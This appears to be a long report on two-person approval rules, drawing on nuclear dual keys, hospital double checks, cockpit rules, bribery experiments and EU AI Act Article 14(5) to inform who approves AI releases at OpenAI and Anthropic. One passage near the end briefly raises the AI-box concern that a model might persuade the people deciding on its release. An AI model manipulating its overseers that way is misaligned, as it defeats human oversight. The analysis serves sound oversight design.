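During the Cold War, some American nuclear weapons could be used only if two governments consented. From the late 1950s until 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in England. A British officer's key controlled the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could fire a nuclear-armed Thor alone. In 1963 Canada accepted American warheads for its Bomarc missiles, which were based in Ontario and Quebec to shoot down Soviet bombers. American troops kept custody of the warheads, and both governments had to authorise their use.

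Keyholders from two governments are more independent than two colleagues. The British officer did not answer to the American president, and no American commander could promote or dismiss him. Britain was also much closer to the Soviet Union and could expect retaliation against the missile bases, so it had a strong reason to question a launch that might have looked acceptable in Washington. In an invented example, each keyholder would wrongly approve a launch 10% of the time. If taking the second keyholder from another government lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk that both would wrongly approve a launch would fall from 5.5% to 1.9%.

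A host government with different interests might also refuse a justified launch to stay out of the war. Two governments can still share a source of error. Canada and the United States ran their air defence through a joint command, so both could have acted on the same false warning. Allies also pressure each other, particularly when one supplies the other's defence.

Britain argued most sharply about whether the host's key was real after the Thors had gone. When American cruise missiles arrived in England in 1983, Britain had no physical key to them. Ministers relied on an understanding from the early 1950s that the use of American bases in an emergency would be a joint decision in the light of the circumstances at the time. Critics in several parties wanted a British key because they feared that, in a crisis lasting minutes, the promise of a joint decision would amount to a phone call at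 most. The government answered that the understanding was effective, and that a dual key would have required Britain to buy the missiles.

The American key could also be weak. When members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in 1960, they saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. The United States then began fitting its weapons with coded locks.

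Britain could use its key to stop a Thor missile from launching, but it couldn't stop the United States from starting a nuclear war with missiles and bombers based elsewhere. An outside keyholder at an AI company would have the same problem if the company could release a nearly identical system without her. If the company chose and paid her, she would also be less independent than a foreign government, and the same concern applies to outside evaluators.

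### Two men who may have prevented a launch

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported an American missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

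Petrov held no launch key, and nobody asked him to approve a strike. He judged the evidence before it reached the people who could order one. If he had reported the attack as real, they might all have received the same false warning, and a second or third approval would have helped little. He later said he had been only about half sure, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

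Accounts differ on how close this came to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision to launch could have rested on one warning system, because the leadership would have wanted confirmation from others. That is plausible, but relations were very tense that month, and nobody can know how the leaders would have responded to a confident report of an attack.

The American system applies part of Petrov's reasoning by comparing satellite data with ground radar, which relies on different physics and so is less likely to produce the same error. Knight-Boyle points out that radar might confirm a launch only about ten minutes after it happened, and the president could order a strike before then. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI tools used in ordinary intelligence work could be a newer source of shared error,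 shaping what leaders believe during a crisis without their knowing it.

Vasily Arkhipov's case is closer to a two-key rule. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire it, two said yes, and Arkhipov refused.

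The evidence for that vote is thin. In Orlov's account, Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Other veterans doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order to ready the nuclear torpedo. Accounts also differ on whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be sailing on that boat. He may have had a veto, or just been a respected colleague who helped a frightened Savitsky calm down.

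If he did have a veto, only one of the three officers had to stay calm enough to refuse. Suppose that under such strain each officer independently had a 50% chance of agreeing to fire. A captain who decided alone would have fired half the time, and all three would have agreed only 12.5% of the time. But the officers breathed the same bad air and heard the same explosions, so their judgements were probably far from independent.

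We also can't use these stories to estimate how often one person will make the right choice, because they became famous for ending well. They do show that the person a two-key rule guards against can also be the one who prevents a disaster. Requiring several people's consent lets such a person stop an action even if everyone else wrongly supports it. The American president's advisers could try to talk him out of a launch, as Arkhipov may have done with Savitsky, but none of them has a legal veto.

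## Second checkers in hospitals, cockpits and bribery experiments

The absence of unauthorised missile launches is weak evidence of how often a second person catches a first person's error. Other fields have better data. A large hospital can give well over a thousand doses of medicine a day, so researchers can count errors with and without a second check. European airlines adopted a two-person rule for the cockpit in 2015, and German airlines dropped it two years later. Economists have run the same bribery game with one official and with two.

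### Independent and primed checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription herself and compares the result with what is in the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her the drug or the dose, and she checks whether it is right. People tend to see what they expect, so if the first nurse has misread the prescription, the second may well miss the mistake. Priming raises r, the correlation between the two checkers' errors.

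In 2016 trained observers on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent check for most medicines and set out each nurse's part in a flow chart. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check compared what the nurses gave with the children's records.

| Second check, where policy required one | Doses | Share |
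|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a double check and 71 when they didn't. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, except in timing, so many of the errors may not have been dangerous. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 21% higher.

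This is fairly strong evidence that primed checks don't do much, but only 231 doses lacked a full check, which is too few to show that primed checks do nothing. It isn't evidence about independent checks, because hardly anyone performed them. The policy included a long explanation of why the second nurse should work separately. Nurses nearly always fetched a second person, as the policy required, but they also nearly always told her the answer. An AI company that does no more than write independence into its release policy should expect its keyholders to behave in much the same way.

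The second check took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

The nurses did better with checks they chose to make. Policy left the decision to them for another 1,577 doses, and they asked for a second check on 416. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which suggests that nurses asked when they were unsure and so gave their colleague a real question to answer. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing two things at once, so calmer moments could explain some of the difference in errors. If the first explanation is right, a keyholder who takes a specific doubt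 to her colleague will get more help than one who only needs his signature.

### Trials of double-checking

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues had already looked for evidence from other hospitals in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 studies published up to October 2018 and rated three as good. One of the three, which followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses carried out the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that they did not have enough evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors.

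The good study with no significant difference was a simulation in which researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. In one group, a single nurse was responsible for the check, and 9% noticed a wrong dose. In the other group, both nurses had to check, and 33% noticed it, so two thirds of the pairs still missed it. Two independent nurses who each notice 9% of errors should together notice about 17%, so the pairs did better than independence alone can explain. With so few pairs, this may be luck. It may also be due to the drugs, since the group with two checkers gave insulin, which nurses know to be dangerous, and the other group gave a sedative.

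In the simulation, one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of check, pairs found the wrong dose more often when they checked independently than when one nurse primed the other. Some junior nurses also failed, out of deference, to correct a senior colleague's error.

An older randomised trial on Australian wards for elderly patients covered 129,234 doses. It recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one, a reduction of nearly a third. But the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and a second nurse may affect which errors people report as well as how many they make.

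The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals on preventing medication errors, objected to the pessimistic reading in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce, but recommended using independent checks selectively rather than giving them up. That seems fair, since trials in which almost nobody checks independently can't show that independent checks fail. But the low rate of independent checking in those trials does show that hospitals have great difficulty getting it done.

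### Checks that skip the error, and checks that miss it

Even a nurse who does check can leave out the step that matters. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors made while ordering or preparing drugs were still present at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error, and in the other 15 their check didn't cover that step. If a double check caught even one error in ten, the chance of missing all 29 would be about 5%, assuming the errors were unrelated.

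In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation from December 2025, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items. In the rest of the exercise, the same people found or avoided a median of six of eight planted errors and hazards. Their poor double checking therefore looks more like shirking than a lack of skill, though they may also have thought the exercise didn't need a double check.

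Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medicine rooms, had no second nurse available or thought the risk was low. Some junior nurses hesitated to question a senior nurse's work, and each checker could come to rely on the other.

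Four of the 14 studies tested ways to get nurses to follow the procedure more often. Compliance rose after training combined with visual reminders and tools for both nurses to sign, after continuing feedback, and when a barcode system let managers audit the checks. None of the 14 studies was a randomised trial. Many studies in this field count a check as done if it was recorded, so the remedies may produce more signatures without more independent thought. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining the independent check precisely, requiring it only in higher-risk situations, and giving nurses the staff and time to do it.

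*Medical error in neonatal units*, published in 2026, surveyed 89 Italian units. Of the 35 that double-checked only the riskiest drugs when preparing medicines, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 that double-checked everything and 9 of the 24 that had no second check. If less double-checking explained the difference, the units with none should have done worst. It is more likely that units with many errors, or with staff who report them readily, had introduced checks for their most dangerous drugs.

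The hospital evidence supports requiring only a small number of second checks on release decisions and setting aside enough time for each. The company should also record what the second keyholder examined, because her signature alone doesn't show that she examined anything.

### The Germanwings rule

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 4U9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep out hijackers, but the door also let the co-pilot exclude the captain, the only person who could have taken over the controls.

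Three days later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), which temporarily recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, another crew member, usually a flight attendant, would take his place. DW's *Airlines bring in two-person cockpit rule* (2015) reported that Lufthansa and Air Berlin planned to adopt the rule immediately, and that the practice was already standard in the United States.

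The cockpit rule is weaker than a two-key rule, because a pilot doesn't need the flight attendant's consent to put the aircraft into a dive. She also can't judge most of what he does, so the U.S. Air Force wouldn't count the two as a team under its two-person concept. But she can open the door to let the other pilot back in. Someone who can't assess a decision may still be useful if she can bring back the person who can. An AI company could give a junior employee that role by letting her halt a release until both keyholders are present.

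The second person can also be dangerous. A flight attendant in the cockpit can reach the controls and has only one pilot to overcome. Suppose a lone pilot will try to crash the aircraft with probability a, the flight attendant would stop him with probability s, and she will crash it herself with probability b. The rule reduces the risk only if a·s is greater than b. If she is a tenth as likely to crash the aircraft as the pilot is to try, she must be able to stop more than one in ten of his attempts. Sagan had a similar worry about extra guards at nuclear sites, who can also do damage alone, unlike a keyholder.

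### Why airlines dropped the rule

Pilots' unions disliked the rule from early on. In February 2016 the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, complained that the measures taken after the crash, including the two-person recommendation, had not come from a structured assessment of threats and risks. It added that the crash was an extremely rare event (ECA 2016).

EASA asked the industry for its views that winter, and 3,784 people and organisations from 56 countries replied. Since 86% of the answers came from individual pilots, EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) also gives results for a group of 268 respondents, made up of all the airlines, national authorities and trade associations that replied and a sample of the individuals. Of these, 165 didn't think the recommendation effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Their complaints included distraction in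 the cockpit, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and the lack of clear instructions about what the second person should do. The most commonly suggested alternative was better medical and psychological support for pilots.

EASA warned that the sample might not represent the sector. The survey also measured opinions, and pilots had an understandable reason to resent a rule that treated them as suspects. No survey could show whether the rule would prevent deliberate crashes, which are too rare for a year of experience to reveal a difference.

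In July 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. OPSGROUP (2016), a network of people in flight operations, found the new text rather loose. It pointed out that a flight attendant who wasn't allowed to sit in a pilot's seat would often need to unfold an awkward spare seat.

German airlines dropped the two-person cockpit rule in April 2017. Their association said an evaluation had shown no gain in security, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). It also objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", as quoted by Associated Press (2017). The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017) explained that an unauthorised person might get in each time the door opened. The airlines had meanwhile given pilots psychological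 counselling and testing, which might prevent a pilot from becoming dangerous.

### The rule's return in 2026

On 18 May 2026 EASA again recommended two people in the cockpit, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026). This time its main concern was a pilot falling ill while alone in the cockpit, with the other pilot locked out. It listed four serious events since 2012 in which one pilot was alone in the cockpit, including Germanwings and a Lufthansa incident in 2024. But it still considered both sudden illness and deliberate acts very unlikely.

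EASA also said that experience in the United States, China, Japan and at some European airlines showed that the risks of the rule didn't outweigh the danger of a pilot locked out of the cockpit. It gave no figures. Its new conditions answer most of the earlier complaints:

| Complaint in 2016 and 2017 | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The door opens too often | Pilots announce breaks in advance, and the crew change over quickly |
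| The second person distracts the pilot or could touch the controls | She sits away from the pilots' seats and trains in avoiding distraction |
| Nobody has defined her role | She works the door and raises the alarm if the pilot collapses |
| The cabin loses a crew member | The airline plans for the extra work and doesn't send senior cabin crew |

Nobody has tested these conditions one by one. They are sensible because they restrict the second person to the job she is there to do. The recommendation remains voluntary, and national authorities may accept other measures if an airline can show they are equally safe. A pilot's illness is also an easier case than malice, because a flight attendant can see that he has collapsed and he won't try to deceive her.

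EASA is firmer about the second pilot, who is trained to find errors in the first one's work. It had been studying whether large airliners could fly with one pilot, and concluded that this would need more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that the risks EASA couldn't adequately control with present cockpits included illness, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

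### Two officials and a bribe

Anti-corruption organisations often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to carry out a piece of business together. If an official can take a bribe only with a colleague's agreement, an honest colleague should be able to stop him. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

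Each group played ten rounds. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery, but the game had the structure of a corrupt deal.

1. A briber offered an official between 0 and 12 units of money. The experimenter tripled the offer.
2. The official accepted or rejected it.
3. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, or keep the money and do nothing. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to a charity.

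With an offer of 5 units, for example, the briber and the official each gained 11 from a completed deal, and outsiders lost 24.

In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Any disagreement after that counted as a refusal, so each official had a veto throughout.

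| Who decided | Corrupt deals completed | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 |
| Two officials sharing the bribe and the cost | 42% | 4.2 |

If the two officials had judged independently and each had been as corrupt as a lone official, they would have completed about 6% of the deals. If one had always copied the other, they would have completed 25%. They completed far more than that, so no value of r between 0 and 1 can explain the result. The two-key calculation is valid only if each person judges as well with a partner as alone, and these officials did not.

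Schikora recorded the officials' first choices, which show how often an initial refusal still ended in a corrupt deal. When each official received the full bribe, the two disagreed at first in 32% of deals, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they shared the bribe, they disagreed at first in 39%, and 53% of those disagreements ended the same way. If the first refusal had been final, and the officials had voted the same way under that stricter rule, they would have completed only about 24% of deals in the first version and 22% in the second. Pairs would still not have been much more honest than individuals, perhaps because the partners had already influenced each other by the later rounds.

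The messages suggest how the more willing partner won. Of 132 statements, 56% were about how to get more money from the briber in the long run, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone did raise the harm, a partner usually replied by arguing for keeping the arrangement going. Discussion made it easier for partners to collude, and pairs bargained more shrewdly than individuals. They tended to refuse the favour after small offers and grant it after large ones, which taught the briber to pay more.

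Some features of the game make it a harsher test than a real two-key rule would face. Players could not report a partner and did not risk dismissal or prison, although the 4-unit cost of the favour stood in for such risks. The same people also played together for ten rounds, so a reliable corrupt relationship was profitable. An official who took the money but withheld the favour counted as having stopped the deal, so the lone officials' lower rate partly reflects their willingness to cheat the briber rather than honesty.

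### Later bribery experiments

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got more encouraging results when two people, rather than one, decided whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference in a game played once, but pairs paid fewer bribes when the game was repeated. The result is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about its own staff paying bribes, but it doesn't overturn Schikora's finding about the people who receive them.

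The role of discussion is also less certain than Schikora's messages suggest. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) found no significant difference between pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate and pairs who couldn't, though it is a student's seminar paper and so weak evidence. In Schikora's game, the officials also saw each other's votes before they exchanged any messages, and that alone may have swayed some of them.

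Schikora's first votes suggest making the keyholders vote separately and letting a single refusal end the matter, but no bribery experiment here tested that change. One drawback would be that keyholders who can't talk can't correct each other's honest mistakes. They could still discuss the evidence after a refusal, as long as the request stayed refused until there was something new to consider. The game also gives a little support to keeping people who gain from a release out of the decision, because the rate of corrupt deals fell from 47% to 42% when the officials had to share the bribe, even though the bribers offered more.

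## A two-person rule in law: the EU AI Act on biometric identification

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, includes a two-person rule. The rule covers systems that identify people in a crowd or a video by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately check and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Psychologists' studies of face matching provide direct evidence of how often one person gets it wrong and what difference a partner makes.

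### What Article 14(5) requires

The rule is paragraph 5 of Article 14, on human oversight, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in full in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* It applies to remote biometric identification systems, which the Act defines as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). An example is software that compares every face in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The definition excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as the one that unlocks a phone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

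The organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both need "the necessary competence, training and authority". The company that makes the system must either build in measures to ensure this or specify measures for the organisation to carry out. It could, for example, design the software so that no alert reaches officers on the street until two reviewers have confirmed it, or it could specify a written procedure, which is easier to ignore.

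Competence and training help a reviewer recognise a wrong match, and authority lets her stop anyone from acting on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight also takes self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, and an intention to reduce the risk. Article 14(5) mentions neither. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. A reviewer's power to refuse a match is a pseudo-option if her supervisor ignores her refusals.

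The requirement for two separate checks does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

### How the rule developed, and when it starts

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required two people to verify and confirm each match, but did not require them to do so separately. The Council, which represents the national governments, added the word "separately" and the exemption in its version of December 2022. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added the words about competence, training and authority. The final Act kept all of these additions.

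Police use of biometrics was one of the largest obstacles in the last round of talks, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Some lawmakers wanted a full ban, but negotiators let police use remote identification in public places under certain conditions. Article 14(5) is separate from those conditions and also covers searches of recorded video.

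The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed the rule to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

The rule applies to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but private users of older systems have no such deadline. A company that installs an existing model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without a second reviewer as long as its design does not change significantly.

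### How well people match faces

Strangers are much harder to recognise in photographs than friends, though most people expect to do equally well with both. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had served or trained.

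An employer that wants competent reviewers should therefore test applicants instead of relying on experience. Some training does help. In experiments by Towler (2021), six minutes of instruction to look at ears and marks such as scars and freckles improved accuracy by 6%. The benefit was greatest when these features were clearly visible, which they often aren't in security camera footage.

*Unfamiliar Face Matching* (Dowsett and Burton, 2015) tested whether two people match faces better than one. In the first experiment, 60 students judged whether each of 40 pairs of good photographs showed the same person, and half of the pairs did. Students working alone were right 80.3% of the time, with individual scores from 50% to 95%. Those who discussed each pair with a partner and gave a joint answer did significantly better. Giving answers to an experimenter in the room did not improve accuracy,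 so the benefit probably came from the discussion rather than from another person's presence.

A pair could also gain simply by adopting the better partner's answers. In the second experiment, 18 pairs scored 93.9% together, while their better members had scored 90.6% alone, a difference that could easily be chance. But on harder photographs, another 18 pairs scored 86.7%, compared with 80.6% for their better members, a difference unlikely to be chance. The weaker partners also improved when they worked alone afterwards. That may partly reflect a return to their usual level after a bad first test, although 18 people who worked alone throughout showed no similar gain.

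This is good evidence for letting people confer, but Article 14(5) requires separate checks. Like any two-key rule, this reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. If each reviewer errs 20% of the time, two independent reviewers will wrongly accept 4% of the false matches and wrongly reject 36% of the true ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is still 20%, whereas discussion reduced total errors in Dowsett and Burton's experiments.

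Discussion can also introduce errors. Dowsett and Burton cite research in which people agreed with a group by giving answers they didn't believe, and eyewitnesses who talked to each other came to share the same mistakes. They also describe a study in which the separate answers of 32 people, once pooled, were almost perfectly accurate. Several people can therefore be more accurate than one without conferring, if someone combines their answers by a method other than a unanimous vote.

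### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer accepts 14% of them, as the passport officers did. One reviewer would accept 140. If two reviewers' errors were independent, both would accept the same false match in about 20 cases (0.14² × 1,000).

If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, he may adopt it. If he does so half the time, r = 0.5 in the correlation formula, and together they accept 0.14² + 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 8%, which is 80 false matches. That rate of copying is a guess, because none of these studies measured how often face reviewers copy each other.

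Even if reviewers never copy each other, 20 is too low, because some strangers look alike to almost everyone. If one false match in five is a lookalike, and each reviewer accepts half of the lookalikes and 5% of the other false matches, each still accepts 14% of false matches overall. But two reviewers working separately will both accept 50 of the 200 lookalikes and 2 of the other 800, for a total of 52.

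| False matches accepted, out of 1,000 | All equally hard | One in five a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 140 | 140 |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 80 | 96 |
| Two, judging separately | 20 | 52 |

In both columns, copying half the time loses half the benefit of the second reviewer. Real systems search a whole database for the most similar face, so they tend to find lookalikes. They may therefore do worse than the table, and 14% may be too low for a single reviewer.

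### What "separately" has to mean

The Act's preamble interprets the requirement leniently. The two reviewers may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to record both checks automatically in its log. Such a log can't show that the second person made up her own mind. For example, the Sydney nurses would have produced a nearly perfect log even though their checks were primed.

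The software should at least hide each verdict until both reviewers have given theirs. But if an organisation saves time by sending the second reviewer only the matches her colleague has accepted, she will know his verdict whenever she receives a case. To prevent this, the organisation must either send both reviewers every match or include some rejected matches among hers.

A harder problem is that both reviewers know the system has found a match. Separating them could keep one from influencing the other, as one nurse does in a primed hospital check, but it would not remove the machine's influence on both. The Act requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of their tendency to trust the system too much, but awareness may not be enough. The software could instead show several similar faces without marking the one the system chose, and sometimes leave that one out, so that each reviewer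 would have to find the match herself.

The rule also has a gap, because it requires two confirmations but doesn't limit how many people an organisation may ask. If each reviewer independently confirms 14% of false matches, an operator who asks up to five colleagues until two agree will act on 14.7% of false matches, slightly more than a lone reviewer would. A single refusal should therefore be final unless a better image turns up.

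### Testing compliance

The rule doesn't apply until the end of 2027, so nobody can yet say how well organisations comply. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check human oversight in general. An auditor can use a checklist, which might include whether reviewers have been trained and whether the system has a stop button. This is quick, but an organisation could pass even if its oversight is poor. Researchers can also test whether the people in charge notice the system's mistakes. This gives much better evidence, but it is expensive, requires expertise in experiments, and may need repeating whenever the system or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

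Article 14(5) should be one of the easier requirements to test by experiment, because a tester can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. Langer and colleagues point out that some of the Act's aims, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer. Over a few months, an inspector could plant 300 known false matches among the real ones, much as a company might plant unsafe release requests. At the passport officers' error rate, a lone reviewer would accept about 42, an independent pair about 6, and a pair in which the second reviewer copies her colleague half the time about 24. If the second reviewer normally sees her colleague's verdict, the inspector could also attach a fake approval to some of the false matches and count how many more she accepts.

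### The exemption

The exemption could cover the cases where a wrong match does the most harm. The police may arrest an innocent person or an asylum authority may reject a truthful applicant, while a shop might turn away a customer. If every EU country exempted its police and border services, the rule would mainly bind private companies and the remaining public bodies. But the exemption applies only where the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Otherwise, the police must carry it out. Even exempt authorities remain bound by the rest of Article 14, so the person overseeing the system must still be able to disregard a match.

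Governments have some reason to want the exemption. A suspect may leave the station before a second reviewer is free, and a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. However, two reviewers can check a match at the same time, and since they may belong to different organisations, the second could be in another city.

The burden of a second check also depends on the number of matches. If a system at a station scans 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000 (both figures are invented), it produces ten false matches a day. At the passport officers' error rate, a lone reviewer would accept about 510 of them in a year. Two reviewers working separately would accept about 70, or about 190 if one false match in five is a lookalike. The second reviewer would add about ten checks a day, and more suspects would be missed. That seems hard to call disproportionate when a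 match may lead to an arrest. If a system produced thousands of matches a day, the second check would be a much heavier burden, but many more innocent people would also be at risk.

National lawmakers could limit the exemption to urgent cases, though the Act doesn't require them to. For example, they could allow an officer to keep someone in view after one confirmation but require the second before an arrest.

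### Acting on an output, not releasing a system

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) applies only when an organisation acts on a match reported by an AI system. It does not require a second person's approval to put the system into use, connect it to more cameras or let it search a larger database, although each of these would count as a release if the system were a boxed AI. Other parts of the Act regulate how such systems reach the market.

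## Who decides on release at AI companies

Article 14(5) doesn't cover the decision to release an AI system, and most of the rules on who makes that decision are ones AI companies wrote for themselves. At OpenAI, one executive decides, and the board can overrule that decision. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began bringing in outside evaluators to investigate and report.

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

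OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release outside the company, to internal AI agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, and to major changes in how people can use an existing model. A decision goes through four steps.

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and report the results. If the model may be dangerous, they also report on the planned safeguards.
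2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to go ahead and may accept any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive can decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster", so the group doesn't hold a second key. He or his designate also appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group's advice may still influence him, because employees can ask for a summary of it, and he would have to expect them to find out if he overruled a clear warning.

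The board can refuse a release, but its consent isn't required. OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. If the committee does nothing, the model is released, whereas under a two-key rule, inaction by either keyholder would block it. Suppose the chief executive approves 10% of bad releases, and the committee examines half of his approvals and independently misses 10% of the bad ones it examines. Then 5.5% of bad releases go ahead. The same share would go ahead with two keyholders who each approve 10% of bad releases and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they would if one copied the other half the time.

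Reversing a release also achieves less than refusing it. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't recall them.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before employees use it for practical work and another before it reaches the public. It adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, wording that permits a second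 opinion but doesn't require one.

The framework also leaves out persuasion, the capability that matters most in the AI-box argument. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but handles persuasion through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political manipulation. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, does include harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release. Such monitoring may work against election interference, but it would come too late if a model had persuaded the people deciding whether to release it.

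### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has divided the decision a little more. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. It gave the final decision on deploying a model to the chief executive and this officer. How close this came to a two-key rule depends on what would have happened if the two had disagreed. They were also far from independent, since the officer, Jared Kaplan, had founded Anthropic with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others, so both stood to gain from the company's success.

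Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Its rules for external review give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would eventually elect a majority of the company's board. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the trust to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

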